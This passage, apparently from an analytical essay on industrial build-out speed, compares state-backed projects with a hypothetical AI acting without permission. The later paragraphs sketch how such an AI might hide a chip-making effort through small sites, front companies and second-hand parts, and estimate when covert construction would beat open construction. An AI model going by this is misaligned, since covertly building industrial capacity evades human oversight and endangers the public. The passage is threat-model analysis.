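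A government that wants the plant can supply land, money and permits at once, as Stalin did for the bomb after Hiroshima. That moves the project towards the right of the table. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode, raises the possibility that authoritarian states have a structural advantage and could win the industrial race after losing the race to advanced AI. They can overrule objectors more easily. But Hymans found that their leaders are also the most likely to meddle, and a state that can approve a good plant in a week can approve a bad one, like Ajaokuta, just as quickly.

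An AI acting without permission would not wait for permits, but it would have to hide its work. A big chip plant would be hard to hide because it takes thousands of builders, a substation and machines whose makers know every customer. A hidden project would have to use small sites, buy through front companies and make do with second-hand parts, as the Shenzhen team did for its prototype. It could not easily call in the supplier's engineers when a machine broke down.

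In this rough example, a hidden project with no institutional waits takes 0.52 years plus construction, so it beats the open project's 3.52 years only if construction takes less than three years. If secrecy also means fewer trials, and the ramp goes back to two years, the limit on construction time falls to 18 months. A small workshop copying a simple product might be built that quickly, but an advanced chip plant almost certainly could not, unless the AI already controlled an industry that made its own machines.
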